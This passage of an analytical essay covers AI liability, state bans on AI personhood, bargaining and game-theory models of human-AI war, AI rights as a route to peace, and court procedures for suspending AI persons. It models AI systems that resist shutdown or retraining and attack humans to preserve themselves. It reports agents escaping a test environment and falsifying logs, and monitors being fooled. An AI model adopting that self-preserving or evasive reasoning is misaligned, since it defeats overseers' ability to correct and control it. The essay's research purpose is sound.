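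People could still face the penalties. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several possible rules, such as requiring developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or holding liable anyone who knowingly uses an agent that does not. They also propose testing agents before deployment, especially in government, because lawsuits come too late for the worst harms. Officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits, so liability gives them little reason to be careful. A human official may also refuse an unlawful order that an obedient AI agent would carry out.

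One argument for preferring law to a company's own list of values is that legislatures make laws through a public process and courts can settle disagreements about them. The argument is good in a democracy but much less reassuring in a country whose laws are oppressive.

To follow the law, an agent would also need to understand its situation. Breaking into a practice network is legal, but breaking into a real company's is not. The Anthropic models that mistook real companies for simulated targets could have done so even with perfect knowledge of computer-crime law. Checks before deployment would also share the weaknesses of other safety tests. Law-following design is therefore likely to fail in some of the same situations as other alignment training.

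### The case for denying personhood

Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties, as humans and corporations do. One of the main reasons to deny it to AI systems is to keep humans accountable. Cody Maynard, who sponsored an Oklahoma bill against AI personhood, worries that a company could blame a self-driving car for a crash. In Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he says the bill would keep companies from shifting accidents "onto the AI".

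If an AI system could be the only defendant, a company might give it $1 million, let it take a $1 billion risk, and lose no more than the $1 million. This is an example of the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Companies can already do something similar by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets, so denying personhood to AI systems prevents only one way of limiting liability.

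Several US states have acted on this concern. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The essay *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio?* counts Tennessee as a fourth state with such a law, although The Regulatory Review still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June.

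Opposition to AI personhood extends well beyond state legislatures. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), organised by the Future of Life Institute and released in March, was signed by people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama. Its 33 principles include "no AI personhood" and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain extreme harms. Some prominent opponents of AI rights fear that such rights would forbid an off-switch, but Alexander and Simon (2026) dispute this in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*.

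Ruling out the AI system as a defendant does not settle who should pay instead. In the phishing case, a ban on AI personhood does not help the victims, because the user was careful and the victims cannot prove that the developer was negligent. A Missouri bill goes further by keeping liability with the people or companies in control of the system, according to a summary from the Missouri House of Representatives, which adds that owners might be negligent if they failed to supervise it. The phishing victims might still find it hard to show that the supervision was inadequate. A ban on personhood would protect victims better alongside a rule like Rhode Island's, under which the developer pays when nobody else is at fault.

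The Regulatory Review objects that these laws are premature. A legislature can repeal its own laws, so the article slightly overstates its case when it adds that they close the question for good. The reasons to oppose the laws that also declare AI incapable of consciousness are stronger. A legislature can't settle that scientific and philosophical question by vote, and it doesn't need to settle it to decide who is a legal person, since corporations are legal persons and nobody thinks they are conscious.

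### When no human is in control

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who gives a team of AI agents their first instructions and then leaves them to run a company unsupervised. If the agents break the law, it may be hard to hold the founder responsible under existing rules. A legislature could fix this by making founders strictly liable for whatever their agents do. The founder chose to leave the agents alone and could presumably still stop them, so liability would have some deterrent effect.

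Holding a founder liable would have much less effect if the founder were dead, bankrupt or beyond the reach of the courts, or if an agent had copied itself to servers that nobody could trace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that rules designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. This is too pessimistic about the period before a system escapes, because a developer that expects to pay for an escape has a reason to prevent one. After an escape, a lawsuit against the developer might compensate some victims, but it would not change what the system did next.

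Arbel and colleagues point out that if a Walmart employee commits a murder, a court can punish the employee as well as, or instead of, the company. But a court cannot fine an AI system that owns nothing, and Salib and Goldstein argue that other threatened penalties would deter it very little if it already expected humans to shut it down.

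## Would contract and property rights for AI systems make conflict less likely?

If penalties would not deter an AI system, offering it benefits such as contract and property rights might. Whether these rights would help depends on why conflicts turn violent, since fighting usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would.

### Why wars happen when both sides would prefer a deal

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the bargaining model of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In this model, two sides want the same resources and can either fight over them or agree on a split. If they fight, the winner takes whatever the war has not destroyed. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources, each would get 40% on average by fighting. Both therefore do better under any split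 that gives each more than 40%.

More generally, suppose side A wins with probability p and the war destroys a share d. A will accept any share above p(1 − d), and B will let A have anything up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The gap between these limits is exactly d, the share that a war would destroy. (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d). This appears to be a slip, because in the example it would make both limits 40%.)

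There is always a deal that both sides prefer to war if they agree on each side's odds of winning and trust each other to keep the deal. Goldstein thinks both conditions could easily fail between humans and AI systems that have conflicting goals and roughly human-level power.

Disagreement about the odds of winning can rule out a deal. If a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, and humans and an AI system each put their own chance of winning at 70%, each expects to get 56% of the original total by fighting (70% of the remaining 80%). No split can give both sides 56%. With the same losses from war, no deal is possible if each side puts its own chance of winning above 62.5%.

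Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreement. Scores on multiple-choice tests can't be converted into a chance of military victory, there has been no earlier human-AI war to learn from, and biological weapons don't harm software. Either side may bluff. People who think AI systems can never be more than tools may also consider victory certain and see no reason to negotiate.

A commitment problem arises when a deal would suit both sides but one cannot trust the other to keep it. Shifts in power often cause this problem. Suppose humans and an AI system must divide $100 billion of resources this year and another $100 billion next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of both amounts and give the rest to the winner. Humans have a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance next year.

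Fighting now is worth $144 billion to the humans. If they wait, they can get at most $28 billion next year, because the AI system could expect $72 billion by fighting then. Even if the AI system let them have all of this year's $100 billion, they would get only $128 billion in total, so they attack now. Both sides would do better if the humans got $150 billion and the AI system got $50 billion, but the AI system would have no reason to honour that agreement once it was stronger.

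Goldstein expects such shifts in power because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may learn to improve themselves. Some concessions would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI system and gaining the right to improve itself would strengthen it, so a compromise on either would change the balance of power in the next negotiation.

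Another commitment problem affects how far a war escalates. Armies have sometimes kept wars limited without a formal agreement by not crossing obvious lines, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these lines focal points. They work best when both sides have similar things to lose. An AI system may have no civilians, cities or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities, so there might be no obvious line to stop at.

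| Cause of war | Goldstein's remedies |
|---|---|
| Disagreement about who would win | Better tests of military abilities; research into how AI models work internally; war games; AI systems that analyse evidence as humans do |
| Shifts in power | Limits on how fast AI abilities grow and on AI systems improving AI |
| No obvious limits to the fighting | Separate civilian and military AI systems; physical bodies or a territory for AI systems, perhaps Antarctica; published "price lists" that match human cities with computing centres |

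Goldstein also suggests making peace more valuable through trade and giving AI systems a part in democratic government. Some of these remedies conflict. A territory might help both sides limit a war, but it could also help AI systems act together, which Goldstein wants to make harder by building them to think in very different ways. Limiting the growth of AI abilities deals most directly with the commitment problem, but it requires the same cooperation among developers and governments as other restrictions. Trade would instead require a change in the law, because AI systems have no legal right to keep what they earn.

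### Why attacking looks better to both sides

Salib and Goldstein develop the case for trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI systems that have their own goals, can anticipate other people's decisions, and are strong enough that a fight with humans could go either way. The developer, as the owner, would want to replace a system that shared 40% of its goals with one that shared 80%. The system would resist, because it could not pursue its goals once it was switched off. The police and perhaps the army would support the developer, so the system would have reason to treat everyone as a threat.

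In their model, each side chooses once, without knowing what the other will do. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side for good. For humans, this includes shutting the AI system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone. The first number in each cell is what humans get, and the second is what the AI system gets.

| | AI system attacks | AI system ignores |
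|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI system attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring it. If it ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI system. Both therefore attack and each get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

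The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein point out that this result depends only on their order. But the order is also open to doubt, especially the assumption that a successful attack is worth more than peace. An AI system might need people to run power stations and replace broken chips, while people might rely on the system to run much of the economy. If a successful attack were worth only 2,500 to either side, each would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it, even if the AI system had no rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

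### Why duties and protection from deletion may fail

Legal duties would not prevent the attack in this model, because an AI system that obeys them still expects humans to destroy it. But if it expected humans to leave it alone as long as it obeyed the law, the threat of shutdown could be a strong deterrent.

A right not to be deleted seems more promising. Suppose the law forbids humans from deleting the system or changing its goals without its consent, but lets its owner make it work for human ends. In Salib and Goldstein's example, if the owner exploits the system and it obeys, humans get 3,500 and the system gets 1,500. The system prefers this to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans prefer it to leaving the system alone, which would get them 3,000.

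The result is an odd kind of peace, because the system would gain by attacking humans if they became more generous and left it alone. It would then get 5,000 by attacking, compared with 3,000 by not attacking.

This peace also depends on the exact numbers. The AI system must get more than 1,000 and humans must get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. There is enough if a successful attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999, in which case both sides attack as before. Humans also have to keep giving something up for as long as they respect the right, so the AI system may doubt that they will respect it. It has even more reason to doubt this if humans expect it to grow stronger and would rather fight early.

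*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a more generous guarantee. An AI system would own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, and nobody could take them away. A violent takeover would then be an inefficient way for the system to protect itself. The paper adds that the arrangement would protect AI systems from one another as well as from humans, so they would have a reason to support the legal order even after humans have become weak. But humans would have to give up valuable computing power to keep their promise, so an AI system might still doubt that they would.

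### How trade could change the choice

Trade can make both sides better off, so each has a reason to continue it. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 1 if they keep what they have and 3 if they trade. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. The seller can likewise keep both the money and the goods, so neither will risk the trade. If a court would make the cheat pay compensation, cheating brings only 2, and both do best by keeping their word.

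An AI system cannot make such a contract today. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems private law rights, meaning the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injury, which corporations already have.

Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract in which an AI system designs a vaccine in exchange for a month of computing time.

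In the model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. However, an attack can happen only once, and trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the two sides then face a different choice:

| | AI system attacks | AI system trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

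They would not give AI systems every right that humans have. A right to privacy would make a system's strength harder to judge, and rights to copy or improve itself could let it become much stronger very quickly. Each would therefore add to one of the causes of war in Goldstein's earlier analysis. They take no firm position on political rights, such as the right to vote.

Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research which found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. These studies are a limited guide to AI, because all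 the people in them had similar basic needs and none could suddenly become far more capable than the rest.

### How much trade would be enough?

The figure of 1,667 trades ignores discounting, which means counting future gains for less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades required. This is true only if the discounting is very mild. Suppose each trade counts for a fraction δ of the one before it. Endless trade is then worth:

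3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

Trade can be worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.9995, trade becomes worth more than an attack after 3,583 rounds. If δ is 0.999, trade is worth at most 3,000, however long it lasts.

How demanding the 0.9994 requirement is depends on how often the two sides trade. With one trade a day, peace can last even if they value gains a year away about 20% less than gains today. With one trade a month, they can value those gains at most about 0.7% less. The discount also has to cover the risk that trade will stop for some other reason, such as a war between two countries.

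If both sides discount the future by 5% a year, trading is better than attacking only if a year of trade is worth more than about 5% of what a successful attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein imagine many billions of contracts between humans and AI systems, so trade could be worth that much. But there is no human-AI economy from which to estimate either value.

The model also oddly assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total whether it attacks on the first day or after a thousand trades, as if it lost everything it had gained from trade. But humans who had already received a vaccine would still have it after attacking. If each side can keep its past gains, only future trade gives it a reason not to attack. Without discounting, peace then requires each side to expect at least another 1,667 trades, however many they have already made.

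The article's mathematical appendix relies on the same assumption. In its three-round game, cooperation is worth 4 a round, or 12 altogether, and a successful attack brings a total of 10 whenever it happens, so cooperating throughout is better. But if an attacker kept its earlier gains, it could cooperate twice, attack in the last round and finish with 18. Each side would foresee this and want to attack earlier, and the same reasoning leads both to attack in the first round. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in another footnote that lasting cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds.

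Trade could also make an attack more tempting by creating more to steal. If economic growth raised the value of a successful attack to 10,000, each side would need to expect 3,334 future trades, instead of 1,667, to gain more from peace than from attacking.

### Each side still has to trust the other

Even if trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains a Nash equilibrium. An AI system that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Salib and Goldstein accept that their final model is a stag hunt, but argue that both sides should choose peace because it is worth far more.

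How much trust peace requires depends on how much more it is worth. Let V be the value of lasting trade and q the chance that the other side will choose to trade. Trading is the better choice if:

qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

This is the same as q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

| Value of lasting trade | Chance of peaceful behaviour needed |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 20% |
| 14,000 | 10% |

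When trade is worth only slightly more than an attack, each side has to be almost certain that the other will cooperate before it makes sense to do the same. Salib and Goldstein say that a standard test called risk dominance favours peace. In a symmetric game like this one, the favoured choice is the one that does better if the other side is equally likely to attack or cooperate. Peace passes this test only if lasting trade is worth more than 6,000. In the appendix's three-round game, attacking and cooperating tie at 6 each.

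The two sides may also fail to reach an agreement that would suit them both. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers negotiations between AI systems without assuming that they will end in an equilibrium. One system might commit to taking 50% of a resource while another commits to taking 70%. If neither can back down, they may fight.

AI systems might be able to make commitments that humans cannot. DiGiovanni suggests that interpretability tools, which show how a model works internally, could help others verify what it has committed to do. This might let an AI system prove its peaceful intentions to humans, but a government could not prove its own in the same way. A threat is also more frightening if the system making it cannot back out, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding commitments could enable extortion.

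Salib and Goldstein hope that the law itself would build trust, because granting AI systems rights would show that humans understood the benefits of trade and meant to pursue them. Judges, police officers and company managers would usually follow the new law, whether or not they knew the theory behind it. Such compliance is plausible in ordinary business, but less so for a government that fears an imminent attack. Recent US state laws against AI personhood also give AI systems a reason to distrust humans.

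### Would human work keep its value?

Trade can last only while humans have something to offer. They could sell land or computers, but an AI system that already owned these would have no reason to buy them again. In the long run, Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AI systems continuing to want human work.

Humans and AI systems could both gain from trade even if AI systems were better at everything. In one example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work, so she pays Betty $300 to do it, even though Betty takes an hour. Betty has a comparative advantage in preparing the return, meaning that she gives up less than Alice does by spending time on it.

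AI systems can copy themselves, so they are unlikely to be short of time in the way Alice is. Salib and Goldstein think they may be short of computer chips or energy instead, and which one is scarce matters a great deal. In an invented example, an AI-controlled robot needs 2 units of computing and 1 unit of energy to maintain some servers. A human doing the same job needs no computing but 10 units of energy, including the energy used to produce food and heat a home.

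| | Cost of using the robot | Cost of supporting the human |
|---|---|---|
| Computing is scarce: a unit is worth 10, and a unit of energy is worth 1 | 21 | 10 |
| Energy is scarce: a unit is worth 10, and a unit of computing is worth 1 | 12 | 100 |

If computing is scarce, the AI system gains by hiring the human and could offer in return vaccine designs or other things it can produce easily. If energy is scarce, Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They reply that a very capable system might end the shortage by developing fusion power. But it would probably also seek more chips, which need energy to run, so the shortage could return.

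Comparative advantage explains why an AI system may gain more from hiring humans than from leaving them alone, but not why hiring them would be better than taking everything they own. Peace requires the future value of their work to be greater than the value of what the system could seize, minus what it would expect to lose in a war.

Trade could also continue on terms that are bad for humans. In the formal model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), an AI system with strong bargaining power and no concern for humans can push their welfare below its baseline, even if the system depends on them completely. One reason is that a damaging conflict leaves humans with a worse alternative to the system's offer.

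The bargaining model of war similarly implies that an AI system with a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources would demand at least 72% of them. Contract rights might prevent such a war, but they would not make the division fair.

### Could rights make AI systems more dangerous?

An AI system with property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make no difference for most systems, because humans can control a weak system and a sufficiently strong one can overpower humans, with or without rights. Rights matter only for systems in between. In the model, such systems attack as soon as they can if they have no rights, so rights can only prevent a conflict or delay it. Rights do harm if the delay lets a system become so strong that humans lose a war they might have won.

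The seriousness of that danger depends on how likely war would be without rights. Suppose humans would have a 50% chance of losing an early war and a 90% chance of losing a later one, and that granting rights would reduce the chance of war to 20%.

| Chance of war without rights | Chance of human defeat without rights | Chance of human defeat with rights |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 18% |
| 30% | 15% | 18% |

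Contract and property rights for AI systems reduce the danger by almost two thirds if war is otherwise certain, but make defeat slightly more likely if war is already fairly unlikely. Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights would probably do more good than harm wherever they made a difference. But this conclusion relies on their original model, in which conflict without rights is practically certain.

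The rights would also come with duties. An AI system could not improve its own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence. It might have to record how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the system escape control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

These penalties could work better than penalties for a system without rights, because a system with money and contracts would have something to lose. But regulators would still have to catch it, which may be difficult if AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest.

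### Systems that need no bargain

Salib and Goldstein accept that a powerful enough AI system would have no reason to cooperate, but they think it would have to be extremely powerful. To attack while giving up almost nothing, it would need cheap weapons that defeated humans without damaging any resources it wanted. The weapons would also have to work before people could retaliate or destroy those resources.

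However, an attack can be worthwhile even if it might fail and would destroy resources. Suppose a system had a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy 5% of all resources. Its expected share from fighting would be about 90% of the original total. Unless future trade was very valuable, humans could keep the peace only by accepting less than a tenth of the resources. A system could reach this position long before it was certain to win.

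Humans could try to ensure that an AI system would lose a lot by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein suggest that even an unreliable off-switch would help, and Alexander and Simon would combine an off-switch with AI rights through a fair legal procedure. Salib and Goldstein also suggest an automatic "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans lost a war. People could still use ordinary chips, so losing advanced ones might hurt the AI system more than it hurt them. But a dead hand system could go off by accident, and an AI system might attack early to disable it.

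### When should AI systems get these rights?

Salib and Goldstein say AI systems should have rights before they become strong enough to threaten humanity. That point may be hard to recognise in advance, so they would rather grant rights too early than too late. Humans could keep everything a weak AI system produced, so choosing to give it a share would be a more convincing sign of good faith.

AI systems would still need enough skill to benefit from their rights. Salib and Goldstein cite a report of a customer who persuaded a chatbot to give an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. A system that made many such deals would gain little from being able to sign contracts.

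The main argument for waiting to grant these rights is that they might be hard to take back. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay that discusses Salib and Goldstein's proposal, admits that giving AI systems rights in response to signs of misalignment appears risky. Salib and Goldstein reply that if AI systems caused a disaster, people would probably unite against them, and the rights would not prevent that.

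Granting rights early is less dangerous if humans can cancel them when frightened, but also less useful, because AI systems then have less reason to rely on them. A peaceful system might attack first because it feared losing its rights over something another system did. To reduce that fear, a law could let courts take away a system's rights only for its own conduct. Courts would then need to tell one AI system from another, a problem that Arbel and colleagues' A-corps are meant to solve.

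A government could begin with a small trial in which a few weak AI systems kept part of their earnings and could enforce contracts in court. The trial might show whether the systems respond to these incentives and whether courts can handle their claims. It would be a poor test of whether rights prevent conflict, because weak systems have little reason to start a conflict they can't win, even without rights.

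## How could a court decide whether to switch off an AI system that had rights?

An AI system that can sign contracts and own property could still become dangerous, and people would then need to switch it off. Alexander and Simon respond to four prominent critics of AI rights who fear that the law would make this harder: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman, the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

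The Guardian reported in December 2025 that Bengio saw signs of self-preservation in AI and wanted people to be ready to switch it off. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, writes that rights would make AI systems "much harder" to align and contain, and that controlling a system that believes it has rights may be impossible. According to Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, Suleyman later clarified that he would change his position if evidence of conscious AI emerged, but that building such systems would be reckless.

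Speaking alongside Tegmark at Davos in January 2026, Harari called for a worldwide ban on legal personhood for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* quotes Tegmark, the institute's chairman, as calling rights for robots "the dumbest thing we have ever done", but it omits some of his words. In the version that Alexander and Simon cite, Tegmark is talking about granting robot rights "and then making superintelligence", which people might be unable to switch off even if the law allowed it.

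The critics worry that a right to exist might make shutdown unlawful, and that a system that believes it has rights might resist being shut down. Alexander and Simon mainly answer the legal worry.

### Natural and corporate persons

Humans are natural persons. A government recognises that status, usually with a birth certificate, but does not create it and cannot lawfully cancel it. A corporation is a person only because the law has made it one, and the law can dissolve it. Humans and corporations can both own property and make contracts.

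Alexander and Simon argue that switching off an AI system raises a conflict of rights only if the system is a natural person. If it has the standing of a corporation, as in Arbel and colleagues' A-corps, they say the government's power to dissolve the corporation serves as an off-switch. This argument is incomplete, because dissolving a company does not stop the software that ran it. But whoever then owned the servers could switch the software off without violating anyone's right to exist.

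The power to dissolve a corporation is also useful only while a government is able and willing to use it. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) warn that companies run entirely by AI could gradually disempower humans. They report that Delaware is exploring a type of company run by a single AI agent.

Alexander and Simon suggest that a system might need the ability to reason, autonomy, an identity that lasts over time, and consciousness or the capacity for feelings to qualify for natural personhood. It might also need a robust tendency to act morally and the ability to keep promises. They don't think today's systems qualify, and they don't recommend building any that would. They call a ban on such systems a possible "plan A" and their own proposal "plan B", so Suleyman could accept much of the proposal as a precaution in case a ban fails.

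Alexander and Simon say that a system nobody could align would probably not meet the moral conditions for being a person, so the law would not protect it from being switched off. Their procedure may therefore not cover the systems that most need switching off. It would mainly cover systems that seemed trustworthy when a government recognised them and later gave cause for alarm.

### Why suspension is easier to justify than deletion

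Courts often have to decide between conflicting rights, which is called rights-balancing. A court asks whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim and whether a milder one would be enough. In a 2004 case, the European Court of Human Rights protected a public figure's privacy by limiting what a newspaper could publish, because the story was of little value to the public.

Alexander and Simon assume that an AI person would have a right to continued existence, much like the human right to life. The right would protect the AI from permanent deletion and preserve its identity. But governments have a duty under international law to protect people's lives, including from AI.

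An off-switch makes this conflict much easier to resolve. It stops the system but preserves its weights and state, including its memory, so it can later resume from the same point. Alexander and Simon conclude that suspension limits the system's liberty without ending its existence. Governments already limit human liberty for public safety, through quarantine, pre-trial detention and the involuntary commitment of dangerous psychiatric patients. A kill-switch, which destroys the system, is more like an execution.

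They compare suspension to dreamless sleep, except that the system does not age. They also claim that the system loses no future opportunities, which goes too far. A contract can expire while the system is off, and a system whose only goal is to deliver a shipment by Friday cannot meet that goal if it stays off until the following month.

As evidence that preservation is affordable, they cite Anthropic's 2025 promise to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. But keeping the weights would not be enough to preserve each agent, because thousands of agents can run on the same weights. A court would also have to make sure that somebody stored each suspended agent's memory.

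### The procedure

Alexander and Simon describe their plan only in outline, because no AI persons exist. It would work roughly like this:

1. A specialised AI system that is not itself a person watches AI persons for signs of danger. AI persons also promise to report themselves if they notice dangerous goals developing.
2. If a system shows certain signs of risk, the monitor suspends it at once, for a limited time.
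3. A designated agent represents the system while it is unconscious. The system chooses this agent in advance, either a human or another AI, and the government keeps a register. If it has chosen nobody, the review board appoints someone.
4. A board of humans and AI persons hears the evidence under public rules, then restores the system or keeps it suspended.
5. The board reviews each suspension at regular intervals. The government has to justify continuing it, and might have to show that no new alignment technique would solve the problem without harming the system's autonomy.
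6. The system's agent can appeal and challenge the decision in court.

The plan to reconcile AI rights with an off-switch depends on Scientist AI, a monitor proposed by Bengio, who is one of the critics. At Davos, Bengio described training such a system to make honest predictions without favouring any outcome, according to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026).

If a system has already done serious harm, a criminal trial with a higher burden of proof follows the suspension. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict them of a crime. Alexander and Simon would treat deletion as a death penalty and hold it to the same standards. In countries that have abolished capital punishment, such as Canada, a court might never be able to order deletion.

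Even where a court can order deletion, it should rarely do so, because it has to choose the mildest measure that keeps people safe, and a stored system is harmless until someone runs it. The best argument for deletion would be that nobody could keep the stored copy secure. If a criminal group might steal and restart a system that could help it make a pathogen, suspension may not be enough. Alexander and Simon accept that preserving dangerous systems leaves some risk.

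Retraining falls between the two. They compare it to compulsory psychiatric treatment and want courts to examine it very closely. If retraining replaced most of a system's goals, the system might reasonably regard it as a kind of deletion.

### A delivery agent in a port's computers

American courts decide how much process the government owes a person using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. A court weighs three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision and how far additional safeguards would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Alexander and Simon think this test roughly fits AI persons too.

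Suppose the law recognises an AI agent as a person, and the agent plans deliveries for a medical supplier. At two in the morning, the monitor finds it inside a port's crane-control system, using a password it has no recorded permission to use. It may be preparing to do damage, or a port employee may have given it the password to free a delayed shipment of insulin and forgotten to tell anyone.

The agent's interest in avoiding a two-day suspension is fairly small, as long as somebody preserves its memory. The risk of error is large, because the monitor cannot tell which explanation is true. The government's interest is also large, because the agent could disable the port or drop a container on someone within minutes.

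A hearing before the suspension would reduce the risk of error, but it would also warn the agent, which could copy itself, destroy evidence or attack immediately. Suleyman describes a recent incident in which about 1,200 AI agents worked together to break out of their test environment, falsifying records of their commands and editing their logs to hide what they had done.

Suspension can be the right choice even if the agent is probably innocent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent would do $50 million of damage before a hearing could be held, and suspending it would cost $500,000 in late deliveries. Suspension would avoid an expected loss of $5 million, ten times what it costs.

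Once the agent is off, the government no longer has an emergency to justify acting without a hearing, and each further week harms the agent more, so the hearing should take place within days. If the agent's representative produced a message from the port employee, the board would restore the agent. Without one, the board would still have to consider whether a milder measure would work, such as changing the passwords and barring the agent from port systems.

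Some of this process would exist even if AI systems had no rights. A company can already go to court to challenge a government order to shut down its AI system, because the order takes away the use of its property. AI rights would change more for the owners, who can now switch off their systems without asking anybody. Alexander and Simon cover only what governments may do. A law that recognised AI persons would have to specify when a company could suspend one in an emergency, perhaps with a halt system like OpenAI's, and how soon it had to notify the board.

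### How often would the alarm be false?

Alexander and Simon would also allow an AI system to be suspended because it is predicted to become dangerous, even if, unlike the delivery agent, it has done nothing suspicious. They expect this to be the most controversial part of their plan. They point to precedents involving humans, including no-fly lists and software that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, but admit that some of these are controversial too.

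Predictions about rare events produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 AI persons are dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. Suppose also that a hearing for each flagged AI reaches the right decision 95% of the time.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI persons | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Suspended by the monitor | 90 | 999 | 8% |
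| Still suspended after the hearing | About 86 | About 50 | 63% |

More than nine in ten of the first suspensions are mistakes, even though the monitor seems accurate. An alarm might justify suspending a system for a few days, but it would fall far short of the clear and convincing evidence needed for a long suspension. At the hearing, the board corrects most of the mistakes but also releases four or five dangerous systems, so it would want to monitor the systems it restored.

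An equally accurate appeal would raise the dangerous share to 97%, but only if its errors were independent of those made at the hearing. If both relied on the monitor's account, the appeal might repeat the hearing's mistakes. The representative therefore needs access to the original logs and the right to call outside experts.

### Which copy would the court suspend?

The procedure assumes that a court can tell one AI person from another, which may be as hard here as in Arbel and colleagues' work on liability. If the delivery agent had 50 copies at other companies, treating them all as one person would let the court suspend every copy, including those doing harmless work. If each copy were a person, the board might need to hold 50 hearings, or 1,200 hearings for the 1,200 agents in Suleyman's example.

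Hoel and Aguirre consider this a reason to deny AI natural personhood. They argue that a natural person must have a unified conscious experience that endures over time, which today's neural networks probably don't have. They add that even if current systems were conscious, their swarm-like nature would make their consciousness the wrong kind for personhood.

Alexander and Simon agree that it is hard to say what counts as one individual in a language model. They think identity would be easier to establish for a robot that stored its memory and did all its thinking on its own hardware, and that nobody could back up. Their procedure would suit such a robot much better than an agent in a data centre. A legislature could deal with part of the problem by recognising only registered systems that ran one copy at a time. Hoel and Aguirre also want registration, but their aim is to stop AI systems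 from shielding people from liability.

### Who checks the monitor?

If attackers gained control of a monitor that can switch off any AI person, they could disable every AI system in a country's hospitals or ports at once. If the monitor failed without anyone noticing, dangerous systems would keep running. Existing monitors are not reliable enough to do this job alone. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitors accepted the model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation. Scientist AI is meant to be more trustworthy, but it is still a proposal.

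Due process also makes the monitor's job harder. A representative cannot challenge an alarm without knowing what caused it, but publishing the warning signs would help dangerous systems avoid showing them. Courts could let cleared representatives see the details in private, though this would make the proceedings less open.

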